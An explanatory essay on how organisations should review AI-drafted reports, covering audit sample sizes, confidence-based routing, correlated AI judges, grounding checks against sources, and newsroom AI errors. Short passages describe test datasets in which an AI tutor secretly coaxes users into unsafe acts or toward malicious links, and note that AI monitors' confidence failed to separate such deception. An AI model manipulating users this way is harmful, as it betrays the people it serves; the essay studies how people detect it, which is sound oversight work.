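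Suppose an efficient worker gets 75% of jobs right by hand but can't spot the AI's mistakes. With the gains and losses that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, she works by hand when the AI gets 65% right. If the AI improves to 70%, she is better off giving it the jobs, because the effort she saves outweighs the extra failures she has to answer for. The share of jobs done right then falls from 75% to 70%. In the model, this is more common when workers overrate the AI and less common when they are rewarded for visible checking.

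### How many clean audits justify stopping

Checking can stop when the error rate is below q†, but an organisation can only learn the rate by auditing drafts. If the rate were exactly q†, here 0.85%, the chance that 352 randomly chosen drafts would all be clean would be 0.9915^352, or 5%. After 352 clean audits, an organisation can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below q†. Dividing 3 by q† gives nearly the same number of audits.

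A team that decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 560 audits. Auditors who catch only 80% of errors need 440 clean drafts, because some of the drafts they pass are not clean. At 20 reports a month, 352 audits take almost 18 months, and by then the organisation will probably have changed its AI model and will have to start again. Counting claims instead of drafts would be quicker, since nine reports with 40 claims each contain 360. But claims in the same report can share a mistake, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate drafts.

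The number of clean audits needed falls quickly when errors cost less or checks cost more. At the 4.5% threshold in Lijo's experiment, about 67 are enough. The AI that drafted the experiment's briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them, so its error rate was probably below 2.1%. In a separate comparison, the AI reviewer checked every line of 20 such drafts and found nothing to correct. That pipeline cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Lijo could know that the review wasn't worth its cost only because of the audits.

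### Several errors in one text

Lijo's model assumes that each draft contains at most one error that matters. This suits a one-page brief, but a 300-claim report with a 5% error rate contains 15 errors on average. Such a report is almost certain to contain at least one error, so the probability q is no longer useful.

Software testers have the same difficulty, because programs contain many faults. *Optimal Testing/Maintenance Design in a Software Development Project* (Rinsaka and Dohi, 2004) assumes a random number of faults, each taking an exponentially distributed time to find, as in Lijo's model. By the same reasoning, the best checking time for a reviewer who expects N errors is κ ln(N(c − R)/κ), at which point the expected number of remaining errors has fallen to κ/(c − R).

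Here κ is the average time needed to find any particular error, which might be 100 minutes in a long text. With R = 10 and c = 600 as before, the reviewer stops when an average of 0.17 errors remain. This takes 448 minutes if the report started with 15 errors and 218 minutes if a better AI left only 1.5. The main result therefore still holds, because the better AI saves almost four hours and the same number of errors remain.

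Reviewers often read a text in complete passes. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on deciding when to stop, covers a proofreader who finds each remaining misprint with probability p on every pass. If a text starts with λ misprints on average, a pass costs c₁ and an overlooked misprint costs c₂, the proofreader should stop after n passes once

λp(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ c₁/c₂

Suppose that 30 key claims contain 1.5 errors on average, that checking them all once takes 120 minutes (c₁), and that catching an error saves 600 minutes (c₂). If each pass catches 80% of the remaining errors, the first pass finds 1.2 errors on average, the second 0.24 and the third 0.05. A pass is worthwhile if it finds more than c₁/c₂ = 0.2 errors on average, so two passes are worthwhile and a third is not.

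The second pass is worth only 24 minutes more than the time it takes, and only if it is as good as the first. An error that a reviewer has missed once is probably harder to see than most. If she missed it because she doesn't know the subject well enough, she could read the claim ten times without noticing it. *Stopping rules for proofreading* (Ferguson and Hardwick, 1989) extends the theory to misprints that differ in how easy they are to detect and how much harm they do. An editor's simplest remedy is to give the second pass to someone else.

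Other assumptions in Lijo's model matter less. When Lijo replaced the exponential curve with others, including one that starts slowly, the formula for the best time no longer held, but overrating the AI did not lead to slower or better work in any of 12 comparisons. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, escapes are no longer constant. They rise from 0.60% when 30% of drafts have an error to 0.84% when 2% do, so slightly more errors get through with a better AI. In the model, the search also never ends, but a real reviewer is finished once she has opened every source. In the experiment, reviews that checked all nine figures caught every planted error.

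### The three designs on one report

The same arithmetic can compare checking everything, approving the finished text, and stopping at selected points. Every input here is an assumption:

- The report has 300 claims, of which 30 are key.
- 5% of both kinds are wrong, which makes 1.5 key errors and 13.5 minor ones.
- A check takes four minutes and has an 80% catch rate.
- An escaped error costs 600 minutes in a key claim and 20 in a minor one.
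- A person who only approves the text spends 45 minutes on it and catches 10% of the errors.
- At selected points, a person checks the 30 key claims and a random 30 of the others, then spends 60 minutes on the conclusions.

| Design | Work (minutes) | Key errors escaped | Minor errors escaped | Cost of escapes (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,200 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 234 | 1,434 |
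| Approval only | 45 | 1.35 | 12.15 | 1,053 | 1,098 |
| Selected points | 300 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 426 | 726 |

Reviewing selected points is the best option because it catches as many key errors as full review with a quarter of the work. The total for publishing without any review would be 1,170 minutes, which is less than for full review and only slightly more than for approval. Full review takes 20 hours per report, so one reviewer with a 40-hour week could handle two reports instead of the eight possible with selected points. The totals don't count the resulting delay.

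The selected-points design takes more time in total than checking only the 30 key claims, which would take 570 minutes including the time lost to errors. Checking the 30 random minor claims takes 120 minutes and prevents only 24 minutes of loss, but it can warn the editor that minor claims are wrong more often than expected. If she finds six errors among them, then at her catch rate about 25% of minor claims are wrong, and checking the other 240 becomes worthwhile. The hour spent on the conclusions shows no benefit in the table because the table counts only errors in claims, but a single wrong conclusion could easily waste more than an hour.

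### What would change the ranking

Full review is better than checking at selected points when a minor error wastes more than about 94 minutes. The 20 minutes counted for a minor error cover only the organisation's own time. If 500 readers each lose ten seconds to the error, that adds 83 minutes and brings the total to 103. An organisation that counts its readers' time can therefore choose full review where one that counts only its own would not.

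Approval is a better choice than selected points when a key error does less harm than losing about 246 minutes. This might be true of an internal memo whose readers would notice a mistake and ask about it.

With the other inputs unchanged, review at selected points is cheapest when between about 2% and 23% of claims are wrong. Just below that range approval is cheapest, and at slightly lower error rates no review is. Above the range, full review is cheapest. Full review is also cheapest if a check takes a minute or less, so good links to sources could change which design is best by making checks faster. The figure of four minutes per check is a guess, and an organisation can time its own checks, as newsrooms have done, before relying on it.

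The catch rate is harder to know without planting errors. Suppose the reviewer is tired and catches only 50% of the errors in the claims she checks. Full review then comes to 1,785 minutes, far more than publishing without review. Selected points come to 1,005 minutes, still less than the 1,098 for approval if approval still catches 10%. That advantage shrinks from 372 minutes to 93, and it disappears if the catch rate falls to 40%. Assuming the same catch rate for full review and selected points also favors full review, because a reviewer is more likely to tire when checking 300 claims than when checking 60.

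Checking at selected points also depends on the editor knowing which claims are key. If she mistakes six of the 30 key claims for minor ones and checks six minor claims instead, the total rises from 726 minutes to about 850. She would have to misjudge about 18 of the 30 before the total for approval was as low.

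## Choosing which items a person checks

The editor of the 300-claim report checked every key claim and picked 30 of the others at random. She would find more errors in the same time if she knew which claims were doubtful. Routing means sending some items to a person and letting the rest through with only automated checks. It helps only if the software's confidence is lowest on the items it gets wrong, and if the person does better on those items than the software did.

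### How routing works

For the claims in the phone report, routing might go like this:

1. Software checks every claim for simple faults, such as a cited study that doesn't exist or a number that doesn't appear in it. Claims that fail go back for repair.
2. An AI checker scores the remaining claims. It might compare each claim with its source ten times and use the share of runs that reach the same verdict as its confidence. Alternatively, two AI models check the claim and the software records whether they disagree.
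3. Every claim that the checker rejects or scores below a threshold goes to the editor.
4. The editor also gets a random sample of the claims above the threshold. The software mixes these in with the others, so that she can't tell which ones it had passed.
5. The organisation uses her findings to adjust the threshold.

The expected-loss rule sets the confidence threshold for sending a claim to the editor. The earlier break-even error rates were 0.83% for key claims and 25% for minor ones, so the editor should see key claims with confidence below about 99.2% and minor claims with confidence below 75%.

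### What the score has to do

Those thresholds make sense only if the score is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten claims scored at 90% are right. If claims scored at 99.5% are right only 93% of the time, the editor will skip key claims that she should have checked. An organisation can fix this by checking a few hundred claims and adjusting the scores to match the accuracy it finds.

A confidence score can be calibrated and still not help an editor choose which claims to check. Suppose that 10% of claims are wrong and the checker gives every claim a confidence of 90%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for every claim. A score used for routing also has to separate right claims from wrong ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for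 random guessing. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC the same, so it can't improve a score at 0.5.

Even a perfect score is of no use if the person makes the same mistakes as the AI. When a person's answer replaces the AI's, the number of right answers changes by

items the AI got wrong and the person gets right − items the AI got right and the person gets wrong

An editor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result if she is right on some of the claims it gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of claims and the editor on 80%. If she misses everything the AI misses, no rule for choosing which claims she checks can raise accuracy above 90%. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she gets 80% of the AI's mistakes right, and a rule that sent her exactly the claims the AI got wrong would raise accuracy to 98%.

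### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It broke a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and reasoned from them to a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, and was fairly well calibrated.

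They then recruited 475 people online, without selecting for fact-checking skill, to judge the same sentences without AI help. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, single raters on 75.1%, and the raters' majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, on 80.6%. Letting these raters decide every sentence would therefore have made the results less accurate.

Jain and colleagues instead used the raters' vote only for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' vote there added about 30 correct answers, or 1.6% of all the sentences, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

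The raters managed about 25 sentences an hour, so 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each of the 30 extra right answers. Using the earlier values, that would be worthwhile for key claims, where an error counts as ten hours lost, but not for minor ones.

The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and 111 of those were among the 280. Routing therefore found nearly half of the errors in 15% of the sentences, but it would have passed the other 125 without human review. The AI was wrong on about 7.6% of the sentences that passed.

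The gain might be slightly smaller on new material, because Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these sentences.

### Showing raters evidence or verdicts

The AI had already searched the web for each sentence, so Jain and colleagues tested whether its work could help the raters. They divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups. One worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for single raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

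| What the raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is implied by the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but did worse than chance when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit on sentences that were difficult for the AI. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

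Other attempts to prevent over-reliance had mixed results. Showing raters two AI arguments, one for each possible verdict, stopped them from following the AI's mistakes, but the raters were only 64.9% accurate, no better than without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were very long. Doubling the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

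Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence. The majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time. Combining it with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters.

### What changed with practice

The round that produced the 91.3% was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A later round supports this. Single unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Accuracy was 90.3% with routing to these raters and 90.5% with routing to raters who had evidence, a negligible difference. Practice could therefore explain about half of the two-point gain.

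The benefit of evidence was uncertain. Of the nine forms of help, only evidence significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had worked, there would have been roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look that good.

The evidence that seeing the AI's verdicts harms accuracy is stronger. In the later round, practised raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 74.1% for those without help. Sending those sentences to the raters who saw the full output gave only 88.9% accuracy overall. An editor should therefore reach her own view of a claim before she sees the AI's. Links to evidence seem harmless, but they may not always save time, because every form of help made the raters slower.

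### Nine datasets and a much smaller gain

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, later directed a broader test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some required a web search or a close reading of a long story. Others were graduate-level science questions or logic puzzles, and the questions in three datasets were about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and three to five people recruited online answered it without seeing the AI's answers.

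Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the routing test because the AI had scored 98.3% on it. They chose the thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and measured the results on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of them and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points more than the AI alone, or about four questions. The study was much too small to distinguish this gain from zero.

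The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have answered nearly 78% correctly, so routing achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Single raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. When the AI's answer was right, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, they adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time, and their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. The larger gain was therefore on questions the AI had already answered correctly, where copying its answer adds nothing to the pipeline.

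### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results agree on checkable facts. In the dataset that required web searches, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the DeepMind study. But this dataset had only 180 test questions, so the gain amounts to three more correct answers, and the match may be luck.

On most of the other tasks, people were much further behind the AI. DeepMind's raters as a group trailed it by seven points, while those in the later study trailed it by 19. More importantly, DeepMind's raters did better than the AI on the low-confidence items, while those in the later study got 35.2% of such items right, compared with 37.7% for the AI. The question format explains part of the difference between the studies. Someone who guesses whether a sentence is accurate will be right half the time, but a guess at an open question about organic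 chemistry is almost always wrong. People in the later study could also consult AI tools, though not rely on them exclusively, so some of their mistakes may have come from an AI.

On the deception tasks, the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The AUROC of its confidence score was about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 on the benchmark as a whole. Routing items to people by confidence therefore gained nothing, even though people caught things the AI missed. In one dataset, an AI tutor secretly tried to get users to do something unsafe. People spotted this 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%, but their mistakes hardly overlapped. People noticed when the tutor was coaxing someone to reveal an email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links. An organisation with a similar problem could route by type of item instead, and send every possible case of social manipulation to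 a person.

Neither study tested experts. A subject editor would probably correct more of the AI's mistakes than a stranger recruited online, especially in fields like chemistry. Newer models have surpassed both AI systems and leave fewer mistakes to correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. An organisation can easily measure its own potential gain by having an editor judge 200 randomly chosen claims without seeing the AI's verdicts, then having a colleague settle the cases where they differ. If the editor was right and the AI wrong on only two of the 200, even perfect routing would raise accuracy by just one percentage point over the AI alone.

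### What AI reviewers find

A pipeline can have AI reviewers read the whole text and flag what looks wrong, instead of scoring every claim. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see how much these reviewers catch. The first set was too easy to catch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting necessary information.

The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only those that worked. A careful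 reviewer would have asked about the missing information.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for errors planted in papers from eight fields. The best system found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

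Combining many reviewers also produces a lot of comments. Litvak's best system made 512 on the ten papers, and the 11 systems in the results table made 3,641 in total. An editor who spent two minutes on each comment would need about 12 hours per paper, although software could merge the duplicates first. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were right. When Nguyen and colleagues released a review tool to the public, most complaints about its comments were about false alarms and trivial points.

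An AI checker can raise few false alarms and still miss many errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published AI papers, with a second step that discarded doubtful flags. Human experts examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 83.2% as real mistakes. But the checker found only 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in other papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper, of which about 3.9 would be real. If it also missed 40% of natural errors, the average paper would contain about 2.6 more unflagged errors.

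### Why nine AI judges are worth about two votes

Adding reviewers helped Litvak because one system was enough to flag an error. Adding reviewers helps much less when an organisation passes a claim because AI judges agree on it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking a claim against its source. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

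n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

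By a rough estimate, panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sets of such questions. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Results from a test with definite answers also support sending a claim to a person when one model dissents, even if 14 others accept it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

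A simple calculation shows how much shared errors weaken routing by disagreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two checkers that wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%, so disagreements between them expose 90% of the better checker's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and disagreements expose only about half of the better checker's mistakes.

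Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, sometimes reading a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one method of doing this, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Better models may not solve it either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

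Software can catch some errors that two checkers share by giving both of them a statement and its opposite. If both checkers accept "marks rose after the ban" and also accept "marks fell after the ban", each has made at least one mistake, and the software can detect this without knowing whether marks rose or fell. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be, so the test misses the error.

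### Auditing the items that nobody flagged

Only a random sample of the unflagged items can show how many errors the scores and the AI reviewers miss. If DeepMind's team had sampled 100 sentences its checker passed, it would have expected about eight to be wrong. Finding eight would put the true error rate between roughly 4% and 15%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that key claims above the threshold still need checking. The sample also shows when the scores are no longer calibrated, for example after a model update.

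US states must review a random sample of food benefit (SNAP) cases every month, and auditors re-interview the households and collect new information. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used these records to simulate how states could choose which cases staff should check before paying. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file, which no state has yet shown.

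An AI that reads the case file can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The auditors can find it because they go back to the household. An editor who audits unflagged claims should likewise go back to the original sources, since the AI's notes may have the same omissions as the text.

### What always goes to a person

A person should check every key claim, however high its score. To safely skip this check for key claims that score above its threshold, an organisation would need to audit about 360 of them without finding an error, and repeat the audit for each new version of the model. The exception is a formal proof that software has checked, where a person needs to check only the formal statement.

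A person has to look for omissions because a missing fact has no score. Someone who knows the subject should read the report for what is missing, such as the largest study or a measure the researchers collected but did not report. Even if AI reviewers get better at finding omissions, the editor should look for them before she reads the reviewers' comments.

A person should check every item of a given type until an audit shows that the score separates correct items of that type from incorrect ones. This matters most for sources that may be intended to mislead, such as a company's report on its own product, because the scores in the nine-dataset study failed on deception.

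The question and the conclusions should go to a person too. Calibration requires known right answers, and nobody has them for whether a report asks the right question. Software can also leave out the question when it divides up the work. In another of their experiments, Xu and colleagues had the AI split each item into smaller tasks and pass the uncertain ones to people. One item was a conversation in which an AI tutor, supposedly teaching gardening, tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The AI that split it produced ten tasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

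## Checking facts against their sources

The editor spends three or four minutes checking each claim routed to her. This grounding check consists of several small comparisons, some of which software already does better than she can.

### The steps of a grounding check

1. List the claims and freeze the list. Number each claim and record its exact wording next to its source. If anyone changes the wording later, the claim goes back to the start, because the earlier check applied to a different sentence.
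2. Confirm that the source exists. Look up its title, authors and year in a catalogue or database.
3. Open the source at the passage behind the claim. This has to be the source itself and never an AI summary of it. If nobody can find the passage, the claim fails.
4. Compare the subject, the number, the date and the qualification. Who or what did the researchers measure, how much did it change, when, and under what conditions?
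5. Judge whether the source is fit to carry the claim. A press release is a poor substitute for the study it announces, and an opinion poll can't show that one thing caused another.
6. Ask what the source contains that the text leaves out, such as a warning about the sample or a second result that went the other way.

The editor then marks the claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to check. Without the third option, she would probably approve a claim whose source is behind a paywall, since she has found nothing wrong with it.

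### A real citation for a narrower finding

Suppose the phone report states that "phone bans raised exam marks by 6%" and cites a 2024 study. The study is in the database, the link works, and the figure of 6% appears in the results. A program that looked only for those things would pass the claim. The editor opens the passage and compares it with the draft:

| | Draft | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | All | The lowest-scoring quarter |
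| Exams | All subjects | Mathematics |
| Rise in marks | 6% | 6% |
| Period | Not given | Two years |
| Compared with | Not given | Similar schools without a ban |

The number is right, but it describes the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils, a much smaller group than the draft implies. The study found no change among the other pupils, so the average mathematics mark rose by less than 1.5%.

The fifth step reveals another problem. The schools in the study chose to ban phones, and a head teacher who bans phones may also tighten other rules in the same year. The study is therefore better evidence that marks rose after a ban than that the ban caused the rise. At the sixth step, the editor notices that the draft leaves out the three-quarters of pupils who gained nothing, which a minister considering a national ban would want to know.

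She rewrites the sentence: "In schools that chose to ban phones, the mathematics marks of the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils rose 6% more over two years than in similar schools without a ban, while other pupils' marks did not change."

### What software can check in 2026

Software can now do most of the second step. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten older AI models and research agents gave as sources. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. For 3% to 13% of all links, the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy either, so those pages had probably never existed. The worst system gave an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of them invented.

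Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell below 1%. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to an existing page. An editor therefore doesn't need to worry about most unclassified links, but she still has to open any that support a key claim.

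An invented reference can also have a working link. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes thousands of suspected inventions in published medical papers, each pairing a made-up title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Testing the link alone would pass these references, so a program has to compare the title and authors with the record that the identifier leads to.

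Software that detects invented references makes mistakes too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) reported that 17% of references in survey papers about AI were invented. A second audit, using the source files of 50 papers, found about 0.14%. The higher figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the citations. At a true rate of 0.14%, a program that wrongly flags only 1% of genuine references raises about seven false alarms for every invented reference. A person should therefore check each flag before anyone accuses an author.

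The rate of AI-invented references looks much worse per paper than per reference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI-invented reference in 60 of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. If every paper had 40 references and each of those 60 papers had one invented reference, 0.5% of all references would be invented.

It is harder to tell whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. Every system that Zhan and colleagues tested on deliberately difficult questions often cited documents that did not support its claims. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) report in *Scientist Crew* far fewer errors in papers that AI wrote from a research team's own results. Their system divides the writing among 30 AI agents, and ordinary code checks each file before the next agent uses it. The code recomputes every number from the raw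 results and looks for every quotation in the abstract it came from. The agents judge only what code can't, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence.

Two people then audited five finished papers, two by this system and three by a single AI agent working alone:

| What the two people checked | Items | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| References | 78 | 0 |
| Numbers | 618 | 1 |
| Sentences with citations | 82 | 1 |
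| Claims | 179 | 5 |

All five faulty claims went further than the evidence. One abstract stated that wrong labels in training data lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The phone report's sentence about exam marks has the same fault.

The system's AI auditor had passed that abstract. It compared the paper's sentences with a list of approved claims, found the claim about logistic regression, and accepted the wider wording. The same kind of auditor had caught all six exaggerations that Nguyen and Bagci planted in another test, in each of three runs. It caught three of the five that arose naturally. After they made the system list what each study had not tested, the auditor caught four of those five, but it also flagged 21 of the 173 sentences that people had accepted. They wrote that rule after seeing the errors, so it may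 do less well on new papers.

Finding "6%" in a source does not show that the text uses the number correctly. Nguyen and Bagci cite an audit of AI-written papers in which most of the unsupported numbers were real values taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

Software can therefore freeze the list, confirm that sources exist, and search for exact numbers and quotations. AI can make a first pass at the comparison in the fourth step, and a person should repeat it for key claims. The last two steps need a person for now. Nguyen and Bagci's citation auditor, for example, reads only abstracts, but researchers often put warnings about their sample later in the paper.

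### The person closest to the material

How long human checks take depends heavily on who does them. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations how long their checks took, but none had timed them. He is not a neutral observer, because two of the organisations, Schibsted Media and the regional daily Bergens Tidende, help fund the research centre he directs, and he is preparing a grant application with the third, the local paper Fjell-Ljom.

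At Schibsted's VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Across all the newsrooms that use the system, it rejected about one in six suggestions in October 2026. A journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Trattner doesn't report how many of the rejections were justified, so the figure doesn't measure the second model's accuracy.

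Reporters at Bergens Tidende write their own stories, and an AI model then writes a short version of each. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter needs a few seconds to two minutes to check the short version, compared with three to five minutes to write one. He guesses that one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing.

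An editor's check adds another minute or two. At their slowest, the two checks together take four minutes, which is no faster than writing the summary by hand. The arrangement clearly saves time only if an editor would also have read the handwritten version.

The reporter is quick because she has already done most of the grounding check. She has talked to the sources, knows which figures need a qualification, and can tell if the main point is missing. A colleague who hadn't worked on the story would have to look up every claim. At three minutes per claim, checking a five-claim summary would take 15 minutes, three times as long as writing it. Trattner also cites a survey of 1,150 US employees, who reported spending nearly two hours on each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. Those documents were longer and the times are self-reported, but the people checking them often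 hadn't done the original work.

People who know the material well can still miss errors when they check a text against it. In April 2026, the *Sacramento Bee* used an AI tool to turn its reporters' work into a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a politician. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, and the reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version without noticing. The publisher described a milder problem, saying an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. People who know the four accounts well may overlook that kind of ambiguity because they already know which witness is meant. So even reporters checking their own stories should have their notes open when it matters who said what.

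In a research pipeline, an AI often does the reading, so no person has read the sources as a reporter would have. To fill this gap, an organisation can have the editor read the few studies behind the key claims before the AI writes the draft.

### Four published errors

Since 2023, news organisations have published many AI errors that a grounding check would have caught. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) keeps a running list. The list includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show how common they are, but the editors' explanations often reveal which check was missing.

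In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had made the list with an AI agent, and a syndication company had sold it to the papers. The *Sun-Times* admitted that its editorial team hadn't reviewed the list before publication. Nobody checked that the books existed, although anyone with a library catalogue could have done so in minutes. Each organisation may have assumed that the one before it had checked.

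In April 2026, the *New York Times* published a false quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks later, and its editors faulted the reporter for not verifying the tool's output, in a note reproduced by Willison (2026). The reporter had skipped the third step, opening the speech itself. The quotation called politicians who switch parties "turncoats", and a search of the transcript would have shown that Poilievre didn't use the word.

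A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica wanted an AI tool to pull exact quotations from an engineer's blog post. The tool refused to process the post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase ended up in his notes as if it were the engineer's own words. He was ill and did not compare his notes with the blog before using them. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) calls this a serious failure of the site's standards, and the site fired him. Although he had started with the original post, he lost track of which words were in it, so he needed to check the finished quotations against it.

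The fourth case is a book about truth in the age of AI. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, recounts that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and was still published with 26 faulty quotations. Editors and proofreaders had challenged its citations and caught obvious errors, such as dead links. By his account, AI tools "fixed" some of the quotations during 15 months of editing. An early check can't catch changes made in later edits. The book needed a locked list of quotations and a comparison with the sources after the last edit.

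These writers made their mistakes despite being experienced. The *Times* article was by the paper's Canada bureau chief. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, relied on AI summaries of reports for his blog. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that 15 of 53 posts contained fabricated quotations.

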